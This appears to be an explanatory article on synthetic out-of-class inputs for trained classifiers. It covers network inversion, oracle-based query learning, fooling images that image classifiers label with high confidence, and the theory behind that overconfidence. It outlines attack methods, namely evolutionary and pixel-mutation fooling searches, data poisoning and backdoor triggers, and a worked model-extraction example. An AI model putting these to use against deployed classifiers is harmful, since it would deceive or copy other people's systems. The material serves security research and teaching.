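# Synthetic Out-of-Class Inputs Generated from Trained Classifiers, and Their Use in Security

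## What out-of-class inputs are and the ideas their history needs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Developers train it on labeled examples, and it then labels new inputs. An out-of-class input is one that belongs to none of the classes, regardless of the label the classifier gives it. For example, television static is an out-of-class input for a cat-and-dog classifier.

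Such inputs turn up by accident, but people also make them on purpose. Anyone who can run a trained classifier can do this by adjusting an input until the classifier gives the output they want. The practice goes back to the 1980s, and researchers have since used generated inputs to query an expert or a simulator, to fool classifiers, to copy them, to corrupt their training data, to train them to reject inputs, and to bait attackers. Some of these uses need inputs that could pass for real ones, but others probably don't, so it helps to clarify early what "real" could mean.

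### Scores, softmax and the decision boundary

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn that list into one score per class, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. A last step called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With n classes and scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

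Every pₖ is positive and they sum to one, so no probability is left for "none of these" unless the designer included such a class.

The formula also discards the overall level of the scores, which would have been useful here. Suppose the scores for cat, dog and horse are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives cat about 79%. If the scores are instead −8, −10 and −10, which one might loosely read as very little evidence for any of the three animals, cat still gets 79%, because only the differences between scores matter. An input can therefore get a high probability for one class just by lowering the other scores.

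The softmax is a sensible way to estimate how probable each class is for an input that belongs to one of them. The trouble is the condition that the input belongs to one of the classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption, which they describe as the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, put much of the blame for confident labels on meaningless images on the softmax's closed list of classes.

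One obvious fix is to ignore any answer whose top probability is below, say, 90%. Bendale and Boult point out that this rejects uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. It helps only if nonsense inputs get low probabilities, and often there is no reason why they should.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier's two highest scores tie. Crossing it changes the label the classifier returns.

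### A classifier with two features

Suppose a classifier has two input features, a and b, and two classes, red and blue. It gives red the probability p = sigmoid(2a − b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and blue the probability 1 − p. (With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, where z is red's score minus blue's.) Since sigmoid(0) = 1/2, the boundary between the classes is the line b = 2a.

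Suppose the red training examples cluster tightly around the point (1, 0) and the blue ones around (0, 2). At the centre of the red cluster p is sigmoid(2), about 0.88, and at the centre of the blue cluster it is about 0.12. The point (10, 0) has a score of 20, which puts p within about two billionths of 1. That is much closer to certainty than p is for the most typical red example, even though no training example lies near (10, 0) and there are no grounds in the data for giving it any label.

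The reason is that 2a − b measures which side of the line a point is on and how far it is from the line, not how far it is from the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observe that linear models in general make more extreme predictions away from the training data, so a point only needs to be far enough away to produce a confident false positive.

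Many deep networks behave the same way, even though they are not linear. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built on the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, much like 2a − b. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, every score changes at a steady rate, so the fastest-growing score gets further and further ahead of the others and the top probability tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the region, a condition that Hein and colleagues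 consider very weak.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Images have a different weakness because they contain so many numbers. In a weighted sum over thousands of pixels, modest contributions from each can add up to a very large score without any pixel leaving its permitted range.

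Not every kind of classifier behaves like this. In a radial basis function network, the scores depend on closeness to stored points and shrink towards zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data, which is about the best a classifier with a closed list of classes can do. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, however, these networks generalise poorly, because units that respond only near a particular point also miss many legitimate inputs. High confidence on out-of-class inputs therefore seems to come from the model families that people find easy to train, rather than from classification itself.

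### Three kinds of generated input

The two-feature classifier is simple enough to produce each kind by hand.

A near-boundary input lies at or close to a point where the preferred label changes. The point (0.5, 1) is halfway between the two clusters, and p there is 0.5. In handwriting, this might be a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and asking a person about it would teach us something. The point (10, 20) is also on the line, so p is again 0.5, but it is far from all the training data. We therefore can't tell from p alone whether an input could belong to either class or belongs to neither.

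Some inputs, like (10, 0), are both out-of-class and confidently labelled. Researchers call such an input a fooling image when it is a picture that people cannot recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues use the older phrase "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. They say that, for these inputs, a good classifier should produce outputs near zero for every class if it has a separate yes-or-no output for each, or nearly uniform probabilities if it has a softmax.

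A wrongly labelled example is an input paired with a label that its content does not justify, whether a person or a classifier attached the label. The input itself may be ordinary, such as a sharp photograph of a dog labelled "cat". An out-of-class input can also be a wrongly labelled example, as when someone saves (10, 0) with the label "red" and adds it to a training set.

Out-of-class inputs are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are much better known. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples as inputs made by applying small, deliberately worst-case changes to examples from the dataset, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The usual demonstration starts from a real photograph of a panda. After a change too faint to see, the classifier labels it "gibbon", though people still see a panda. In that case the correct label is one the classifier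 could have chosen, whereas for an out-of-class input none of the available labels is correct.

The mechanisms behind adversarial examples and fooling images are related, though. If every feature may change by at most ε, a weighted sum can change by at most ε times the number of features times their average absolute weight. With a thousand features and an average absolute weight of 1, changing each feature by a hundredth can shift the score by 10. Our two-feature classifier has only two weights, 2 and 1, so moving the typical red example across the line takes a change of about 0.67 in both features, which is not small. A fooling image can also use many dimensions to shift the score, but it doesn't have to stay close to a real input as an adversarial example does.

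The border between the two ideas is not sharp. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) acknowledges that there is no precise definition of when an example counts as adversarial. An attacker may also have no reason to keep changes tiny. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for real systems in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from a genuine input and found no compelling case. Being hard to notice was often an advantage, for instance because the attack might keep working for longer, but an attacker who couldn't manage it could make a larger change or begin from a different starting point. That seems a good reason to take out-of-class inputs seriously as a security matter, since they don't have to resemble a particular real input.

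### Poisoning, backdoors, extraction and honeypots

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack on training in which the attacker controls part of the training data. The attacker may add examples or alter existing ones. In label flipping, the attacker can change only the labels, and in clean-label poisoning, only the inputs. The attacker may want to make the model worse overall or cause errors on a few chosen inputs.

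A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger pattern and a label the attacker has chosen. The trigger could be a small white square in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally on pictures without the square, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data must get the pattern into the training examples and later into the input that the model is to mislabel.

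Model extraction means training a copy of a model, called the substitute model, on the original's outputs for queries. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any attack that recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters. Three queries can be enough to copy the two-feature classifier. Someone who knows its general form but not its weights could ask for p at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), undo the sigmoid, and get the constant, 0, and the two weights, 2 and −1. Any three points not on a single line would work, realistic or not, as long as the outputs are exact. If the classifier returns only "red" or "blue", that person has to search for the boundary line instead, and queries near it become the most useful.

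The same principle applies to real networks, though they have far more to recover. Developers openly do something similar, called distillation, when they train a small model to imitate a large one. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, distinguish extraction from distillation by intent and authorisation. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list making adversarial examples and recovering training data among the attacks that a successful extraction makes possible.

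A honeypot is a false target designed to attract attackers and expose or mislead them. The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where a defender might run a server that no legitimate user has any reason to visit, so that every visitor is suspect. A trapdoor is the counterpart in a classifier, a weakness that the defender plants during training to attract attacks and make them recognisable.

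### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who write about generated inputs often call them realistic or unrealistic without saying which of several things they mean.

The everyday meaning is that the input looks right to a person. This standard suits photographs but is rather poor for data such as network-traffic counts, because hardly anyone could tell a plausible row of counts from an absurd one by eye.

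A statistician would more likely mean that the input is close to the training data, in the sense that a process like the one behind those data would produce it with reasonable probability. One can train a model to estimate that probability and treat low values as suspicious. But Salehi and colleagues warn that some models of this type assign higher likelihood to abnormal inputs than to normal ones, even though the abnormal ones were not used in training. A high likelihood from such a model is therefore weak evidence that an input is normal.

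The remaining meaning concerns feature space, the numbers a network computes in an inner layer, where inputs that the network treats alike lie close together. Bendale and Boult argue that this is the right place to measure distance from known data. They reason that a real photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the scores for "hammerhead", other sharks and whales. Someone who builds a fooling image usually raises the one score without adjusting the related ones, so the overall pattern looks wrong. To pass a check on the whole pattern, the builder would also have to keep all the other scores in proportion (999 of them in the network Bendale and Boult used). They hoped that any image meeting so many constraints would also look like a shark to people.

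That hope depends on inputs with realistic features also looking realistic, which nothing guarantees. Our small classifier computes only one feature, 2a − b. The typical red example (1, 0) scores 2 on it, and so does (10, 18), which is nowhere near any training example. A check in feature space would reject (10, 0), which scores 20, but accept (10, 18). A large network computes thousands of features, so we shouldn't expect such a match to be this easy to find. But its layers also discard information, and someone who can inspect them can search for inputs that exploit what they discard.

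Conversely, an adversarial example looks right to a person and is close to its original image pixel by pixel, but it can be far from that original in feature space. Bendale and Boult expected their check to catch a hammerhead image altered to be classified as a scuba diver, but to miss one altered to be classified as a great white shark, because the two sharks have such similar patterns of scores.

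Each meaning also has its own test, which may rely on a person, a statistical model of the data, or the network's own inner layers. A poisoned picture may have to get past someone who reviews the training set, while a query sent to copy a model only has to pass the operator's filter, if there is one.

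## Network inversion and questions to an oracle, 1986 to 2003

The first people to compute inputs from trained networks wanted to know what a network had learned and, a little later, to spend less on training data. Their method, network inversion, holds a network's weights fixed and searches for an input that yields a chosen output. Many later uses, including hostile ones, depend on this search or a similar one.

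### Changing the input instead of the weights

In ordinary training, the developer supplies a labelled example and changes the weights. Backpropagation makes this computationally practical. It works back through the layers from the error at the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. Training then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

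Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that essentially the same calculation can be carried back to the input units to give the effect of a small change in each input number. One can then adjust the input and leave the weights alone. According to a short history of the method that Linden posted to an internet discussion group (*Re: Network Inversion*, 1992), Williams tried this on a network he had trained with the NETtalk data, a collection of English words and their pronunciations.

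Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for multilayer networks in general, apparently without knowing of Williams's work. They presented it mainly as a tool for examining networks, for instance to find which features a network responds to or to test its reliability. Linden's history also mentions experiments with handwritten digits. Inversion is useful for testing reliability because an ordinary test set contains only the kinds of input that someone thought to collect, while a search that starts from the output can find other kinds. A person can then judge whether those inputs deserve the network's label.

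*The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of the Stuttgart Neural Network Simulator, describes a typical version of the search:

1. Freeze the weights and choose a target output.
2. Fill the input with starting values. The Stuttgart program gave every input unit the same value, while other researchers used random numbers.
3. Run the network forwards and measure the error, usually the squared difference between its output and the target.
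4. Backpropagate the error to the input. The result is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would change with each input number.
5. Move each input number a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the output is within a set distance of the target.

Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) explain in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* that infinitely many inputs generally share the same output, and that the one the search reaches depends mainly on where it started. Each run finds only one input, so anyone who wants a varied collection has to repeat the search from several starting points.

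### The search on the two-feature classifier

The classifier from the previous section gives red the probability p = sigmoid(2a − b). To find an input on its decision boundary, set the target to ½ and let the error be E = ½(p − ½)². The gradient of E is then

(p − ½) · p(1 − p) · (2, −1).

Suppose the search starts at (1, 0), the typical red example, where p is 0.88. Each step is 5 times the size of the gradient. The first step goes to about (0.6, 0.2), where p is 0.73. The second goes slightly too far, to about (0.15, 0.43), where p is 0.47. After a few smaller corrections, the search settles at (0.2, 0.4), where 2a − b is zero and p is exactly ½.

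This is the nearest boundary point to (1, 0), because every step is along (2, −1), at right angles to the boundary. In a network with hidden layers, the direction can change from place to place, so the search may well end elsewhere. Some researchers tried to fix this by adding a penalty for distance from a chosen input, but Lu and colleagues objected that the penalty conflicts with the target output, so the search may achieve neither the output nor the shortest distance. They preferred to make the target output a strict condition and minimise the distance subject to it, which takes more memory and time.

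Other starting points show that the search takes little account of where the training data lie. From (0, 2), the typical blue example, it ends at (0.8, 1.6). From (10, 0), it hardly moves, because p is so close to 1 that the factor p(1 − p) is nearly zero. From (10, 20), the boundary point far from all the training data, it stops immediately, because that point satisfies the stopping rule just as (0.2, 0.4) does.

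A partial remedy is to restrict the inputs that the search may return. Lu and colleagues put upper and lower limits on each input number, and Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999), in *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*, describe methods that alternate between inverting the network and moving the result back into a permitted set. Limits of this kind suit a problem in which each input number has a sensible range and any combination of values is possible. They do much less for images, because television static also consists entirely of permitted pixel values. (In 2025 and 2026, researchers have searched only among the pictures that an image generator can produce, which is a much tighter restriction.)

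### Placing questions on both sides of the boundary

Linden and Kindermann had noticed that inversion easily produces inputs very close to the border between two classes. If a person labeled these inputs correctly and the developer added them to the training set, retraining could move the border to a better place. The source of the correct labels is called an oracle, and it can be a person, a simulator, an equation or a physical experiment.

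A simple case shows why labels near the boundary are worth requesting. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, consider inputs that are single numbers between 0 and 1, whose label changes at an unknown threshold. If the learning algorithm always requests a label for the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold, each answer halves the interval, and ten answers reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original length. With n randomly chosen examples, the expected error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, because most of these examples fall where earlier ones have already determined the label.

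Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1990), in *Classification boundaries and gradients of trained multilayer perceptrons*, turned this idea into a procedure for neural networks with one output between 0 and 1. They partially train the network, so that it has a rough boundary, and then invert it for an output of ½ to find points on that boundary. At each point they calculate the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Its direction shows the quickest way across the boundary, and its size shows how sharply the output changes there. They use the gradient to place a pair of inputs, one on each side of the boundary, and ask the oracle to label both. They then add the labelled pairs to the training set and train the network again.

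In the two-feature example, the boundary point (0.2, 0.4) might give the pair (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.5). The classifier gives red a probability of 0.62 at the first and 0.38 at the second. If the oracle labels them red and blue, the true boundary must cross the short line between them, and the classifier is about right in this area. If it labels both red, the classifier's boundary is too close to the red examples, and retraining with the new points should push the boundary towards the blue examples. A single question on the boundary would be less informative, because the answer couldn't confirm that the boundary was in the right place.

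Hwang and colleagues reported that the method can need far fewer training examples than random sampling. Their journal version, *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons* (1991), applied it to the security of electric power systems, which broadly means judging whether a grid can keep operating safely when something goes wrong. It mattered that engineers can calculate the answer even for a grid state that has never occurred.

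### People as the oracle

At the same time, Baum and Lang were developing a way to construct questions without inverting a network. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990) describes how they tried to reconstruct an unknown network whose units output only 0 or 1. Each unit in its hidden layer divides the space of inputs with a flat surface. If one example is positive and another is negative, at least one of these surfaces must cross the straight line between them. Baum and Lang took the input halfway along the line, asked the oracle for its label, and kept the half whose ends had different labels. Repeating this locates a point on a surface to any desired precision. For a network with n inputs, n suitable points on the same surface are enough to calculate the unit's weights.

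The method worked well when the oracle was a computer program. With randomly generated networks of 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the hidden units in each of five trials, and their copies were at least 98% accurate on new inputs. With a smaller network of 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, the method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, whereas a network trained by backpropagation for 150 hours fitted only 90% of its training data.

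One of their tests, parity, required an extended oracle. The task was to decide whether a string of 200 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The halfway point between two such strings usually contains fractions, and a string with fractions has no parity. Baum and Lang therefore used the formula of a known network that computes parity correctly for zeros and ones and also returns an answer for everything in between. With this oracle, their method reached 99.7% accuracy on ordinary strings. The questions were out-of-class inputs and their answers were a convention Baum and Lang had adopted, but this did no harm because the convention was consistent and agreed with real parity wherever parity exists.

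In 1992 Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels, but it failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997) that a typical question was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. Freund and colleagues describe many of the images as artificial combinations with no recognisable character.

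This happened for two reasons. Each pixel in an image halfway between two others has the average brightness of the two originals, so the result looks like one digit printed faintly over another, rather than a digit someone might have written ambiguously, like a 4 with an almost closed top. The procedure also keeps halving the interval around the point where the label changes, so people get more and more questions from the region where they are least sure. Angluin and colleagues add that such inconsistency is normal, since psychologists have found that people often disagree with themselves about exactly where a concept ends.

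Angluin and colleagues responded by changing the answers the oracle may give. In one of their models it can answer "I don't know", and the learning algorithm may then label that input either way. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which label the finished classifier gives it. This seems right if the only aim is to read digits, but not if someone might later submit blurs on purpose. They also discuss earlier work by Frazier and others in which the algorithm must learn the "I don't know" answers as well, and so has three possible outputs.

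They proved that several classes of logical formula remain learnable under these conditions, even if an adversary chooses which questions go unanswered. But the guaranteed running time can grow with the total size of the set of unanswerable inputs. For images, that set could be enormous, because the number of possible blurs multiplies with every extra pixel. So although the model accurately describes the problem with the digits, the proof probably wouldn't have made the experiment work.

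Freund and colleagues took the more practical approach of selecting questions from real, unlabelled inputs instead of constructing them. For each input, their algorithm compares the predictions of two randomly chosen classifiers that both agree with all the labels so far, and requests a label only if the predictions differ. The person labelling sees only inputs that really occur, though some are difficult, and Freund and colleagues suggest that this may avoid Lang and Baum's problem. They proved that for certain classes of problem, with no errors in the labels, the prediction error still falls exponentially with the number of questions.

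They also gave a reason to be wary of constructed questions that applies even when people can read them. Suppose there are two types of input, each with its own unknown threshold. A program that chooses questions only for how much uncertainty they remove could keep asking about the first type and never learn anything about the second. Each question would halve the remaining possibilities, and so score well by the program's own measure, but the error on real inputs would stay above some fixed level. Drawing questions from real inputs prevents this because both types keep appearing.

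### A simulator as the oracle

Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003), in *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, returned to inversion, but used a simulator instead of people as the oracle. (Choi had also worked on the 1990 method.) They wanted a network that could show a fighter pilot at any moment whether ejecting would be safe. A detailed simulator of the ejection seat could already calculate this, but each run took about four seconds, too slow for a pilot in an emergency. A trained network would produce a result almost immediately.

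Eight flight parameters determine the result: the aircraft's pitch, roll and flight path angles, its rates of rotation about three axes, its altitude and its speed. The simulator counts an ejection as safe if the seat is at least 50 feet up when its speed falls to 50 feet per second. Trying every combination of the eight parameters at a reasonable resolution would have taken roughly 300 million runs, or about 35 years, and training a network on the results would have taken another three and a half years.

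Saad and colleagues instead trained a network with only five hidden units on randomly chosen flight conditions. They stopped training early, when the network had formed a crude boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and inverted the network to find conditions on that boundary. The simulator labelled these, and they continued training on the old and new data together. The table gives their reported changes in test error.

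| Parameters varied | Initial training set | What changed | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 random points | One round of inversion and labelling | 67% lower |
| 8 | 100 random points | Two rounds | 72% lower |
| 8 | 3,000 random points | Inversion and labelling, average of five runs | 14% lower |
| 5 | 3,300 random points | Inversion and labelling, average of five runs | 19% lower |
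| 5 | 3,300 random points | 73,712 random points instead, no inversion | About 6% lower |

The 67% and 72% figures are the most impressive, but the five-parameter results are better evidence. A hundred points cover very little of an eight-dimensional space, and the network received more data as well as better-chosen data, so any additional points might have produced some of the improvement. In the five-parameter experiments, a random training set about 22 times as large helped less than the inverted points did, although Saad and colleagues measured the two improvements on different test sets. When the network started with a few thousand examples, inversion still improved it, but only modestly.

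Saad and colleagues ran a second experiment that held the amount of training data constant. The network had to divide a desired turning force among the seat's four rocket nozzles, so its outputs were continuous and there was no class boundary to aim for. They found test cases where the network's error exceeded 500 pounds of thrust and used its outputs in those cases as inversion targets. An optimisation program supplied the correct answers for the resulting inputs. They then replaced 127 of the 1,331 original training points with new ones. The number of large errors on the two worst nozzles fell from 26 and 24 to 19 each, and after another round to 18 and 17. This suggests that the choice of points matters apart from their number. But the inversion targets came from the same test set used to count the errors, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is.

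The simulator's labels also helped reduce the more dangerous kind of error. Telling a pilot that an unsafe ejection is safe is much worse than the reverse. In one test, Saad and colleagues generated 595 inputs by inversion, had the simulator label them, and added only the 234 unsafe ones to the training set. The network then made considerably fewer dangerous errors but somewhat more errors in total.

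Skipping the oracle was less successful. Saad and colleagues tried making extra training points by adding slight random noise to the generated inputs while keeping the simulator's original labels. The noise can move an input near the true boundary to the other side, making its label wrong. They saw no improvement in ten runs and suspected that the noise could make the network's boundary needlessly jagged where data were sparse.

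### Why the oracle decided the result

Baum and Lang's method had already worked with 200 inputs when a program supplied the labels. The main change in 1992, when the method failed with digits, was that people had to supply them. Two differences between the digit and ejection-seat projects are therefore poor explanations for the failure. Baum and Lang searched along lines between real examples, while Saad and colleagues inverted a network, and an image contains far more numbers than a set of flight conditions.

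Labeling was easier for the simulator than for the people, because almost any combination of the eight flight parameters describes an aircraft in some condition, however unusual, and an ejection from it either meets the safety rule or doesn't. Inversion could therefore produce strange inputs but hardly ever out-of-class ones. Most combinations of pixel values, however, are not digits, so a method that constructs images freely will soon produce some that have no correct label, and asking more people, or more careful people, wouldn't supply one.

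Even the simulator could not label some extreme flight conditions, because its calculations did not settle on a solution. A missing label is easier to handle than an inconsistent one, because the developer can see which inputs failed and discard them. The simulator could also label unrealistic inputs, but those labels were less useful, and a run was wasted if no aircraft was ever likely to be in that condition.

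A trained classifier can also serve as an oracle, and it has no such gaps because it labels any input of the right size. This later made it possible to copy someone else's model with synthetic queries.

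## Confident labels for unrecognisable images, from 2014

A classifier that labels any input of the right size will also label meaningless ones, sometimes with near certainty. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced what they called fooling images. Most people would take these pictures for television static or abstract wallpaper, but an image classifier labelled them as a starfish or a baseball with more than 99% confidence. The researchers had hoped that the pictures would be recognisable.

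The experiments used two networks. LeNet classifies handwritten digits and was trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small greyscale images. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and was trained on 1.3 million pictures from the ImageNet collection.

### Breeding an image by mutation

Their main method was evolutionary search. It needs the classifier's probabilities but no gradients, so someone can run it without seeing the weights:

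1. For each class, keep a champion, the image with the highest probability for that class so far.
2. Pick a stored image at random and change it at random.
3. Run the changed image through the classifier.
4. If it beats the champion of any class, put it in that champion's place.
5. Repeat for many generations.

How the images look depends on what the mutations change. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own numbers, which start out random and mutate independently, so the winning images tend to look like static. In the indirect encoding, a small separate network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Mutations change this network, so a single mutation can alter the whole picture. For example, a sine function of position makes a pattern repeat, and a bell-shaped function makes it symmetrical. The indirect encoding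 can produce recognisable pictures, since visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some with CPPNs by picking the images they liked.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, a form of network inversion that raises one class's probability. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient until confidence reached 99.99%. Most of these images were unrecognisable too. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered confidence.

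### What the search found

In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced static for every digit from 0 to 9 that LeNet, the digit classifier, labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPN patterns reached the same confidence after a few generations. Some of these patterns shared features with their assigned digit. Images labelled 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images labelled 2 tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

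For the classifier trained on photographs, the encoding made a large difference to confidence. After 5,000 generations, the CPPN images had a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 classes, about the same as natural photographs. The static images had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence.

The poor result for static seems to have come mainly from stopping too early. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and got a similar median confidence, 25.89%, with about 8,000 queries per class. With 50,000 queries, the median rose to 99.91%. They also attacked two later networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and added their own simpler method, SPOOF. It starts with a black image and repeatedly sets a random colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, keeping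 the change only if the probability of the target class rises. The table gives each method's median confidence with 50,000 queries per class.

| Network | CPPN patterns | Static | SPOOF | Pixels SPOOF changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

The medians slightly overstate how well SPOOF worked. Its mean confidence was lower, about 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, because it did poorly on a minority of classes. All three networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the best classifiers of 2026 might do better or worse. Still, an image that is more than 96% black can get a near-certain label, so the weakness doesn't depend on elaborate patterns.

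The CPPN images give some idea of what the classifier responds to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. The search rewards features that distinguish a class from the others, so the rest of the object doesn't need to appear. Many images also repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that AlexNet was adding up local details and that their arrangement had little effect.

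It was harder to generate images that the network confidently labelled as dogs or cats. Nguyen and colleagues thought this might be because ImageNet has many separate breeds, and the softmax requires an image to score high for one breed and low for similar ones. They also suggested that the network was harder to fool about dogs and cats because it had been trained on more images of them than of other things.

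Fooling images can also work on networks other than the one used to make them. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, each gave the same label as the other to roughly 64% of the images evolved for the other. Only 6% received at least 99% confidence from both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the labels matched for 17% to 21% of images, depending on which network the images were evolved for. This is far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes. An attacker without access to the target network could therefore have some success with images made on another network, but would do much better with access to the target.

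Averaging the outputs of three networks with different designs didn't solve the problem either. In 4,000 generations, evolution produced images that received a mean confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

### Adding a class for fooling images

An obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier with fooling images as an extra class. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with CPPN images and got opposite results on their two datasets.

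Nguyen et al. added 6,000 fooling images to the digit training set and retrained LeNet. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those to the training set, and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but they could still evolve new ones that the network labelled with high confidence.

For photographs, they trained a new network with an added class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which also consist of simple strokes.

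But the new network may have learned to recognise the images' style rather than their unfamiliarity. Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. This would be a poor result for a classifier meant to accept drawings, and it gives little reason to expect protection against fooling images made in another way.

Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit from an extra class. The median confidence of CPPN images on AlexNet fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. SPOOF exceeded 97% on all three retrained networks, though it needed three times as many queries as before. Retraining clearly helped only against static on ResNet-50, where the median dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection, but their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They retrained only the final layer, so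 the network could reweight its existing features but couldn't learn new ones. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole network on the enlarged dataset, which probably explains most of the difference.

### Why confidence grows with distance

Nguyen and colleagues thought these confident labels resulted from how a classifier divides up its inputs. It has to assign every possible image to some class, so the region it labels "starfish" is far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. An image in that region can be far from both the decision boundary and any photograph.

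The theorem of Hein and colleagues makes part of this precise for ReLU networks, whose confidence tends to 1 along almost any straight line out from the origin. Such a line must settle in one of the network's finitely many regions, because the regions are convex and a straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it. If u is the line's direction and α grows, the score of class k at the point αu in that last region is α(vₖ·u) + aₖ, where vₖ is a list of weights and aₖ is a constant. The lead of class k over class j is

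α(vₖ − vⱼ)·u + (aₖ − aⱼ).

If vₖ·u is larger than the same quantity for any other class, the lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α, and the constants stop mattering. The softmax gives class k the probability

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead of k over j)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes, so pₖ tends to 1. The leads don't have to be enormous. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 10 over each of the others gives 95.7%, and a lead of 20 gives 99.9998%.

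The formula shows why the theorem excludes networks in which two classes have identical weights, and the rare directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. In either case, another class's score may grow as fast as the leading class's. Otherwise, the theorem holds for any network that is piecewise linear up to the softmax, including those with leaky ReLU units, convolutional and residual layers, and average or max pooling. An attacker can't use the theorem to choose the label, because the direction determines which class scores highest.

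The theorem also needs inputs that can grow without limit, which pixel values can't, so Hein and colleagues tested how much that matters. They took random noise and multiplied it until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the results were not valid images, because their values exceeded the permitted maximum. But when Hein and colleagues moved the values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence from each ordinarily trained network. (Multiplying uniform noise by 28 and cutting off the excess leaves about 96% of the values at the maximum, so the typical house-number case would be an almost white image with scattered specks.)

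Searching within the permitted range was even more effective. On four ordinarily trained networks, average confidence on smoothed noise ranged from 46% to 83%. After a gradient search that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it rose to 100.0% on all four. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax, a common way to make a classifier less confident, doesn't help far from the data, because the top score's lead over the others still grows without limit.

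Piecewise linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention layers multiply together numbers computed from the input. Yet ViT-B/16 was the easiest of the three networks for Gupta and colleagues to fool with static or SPOOF.

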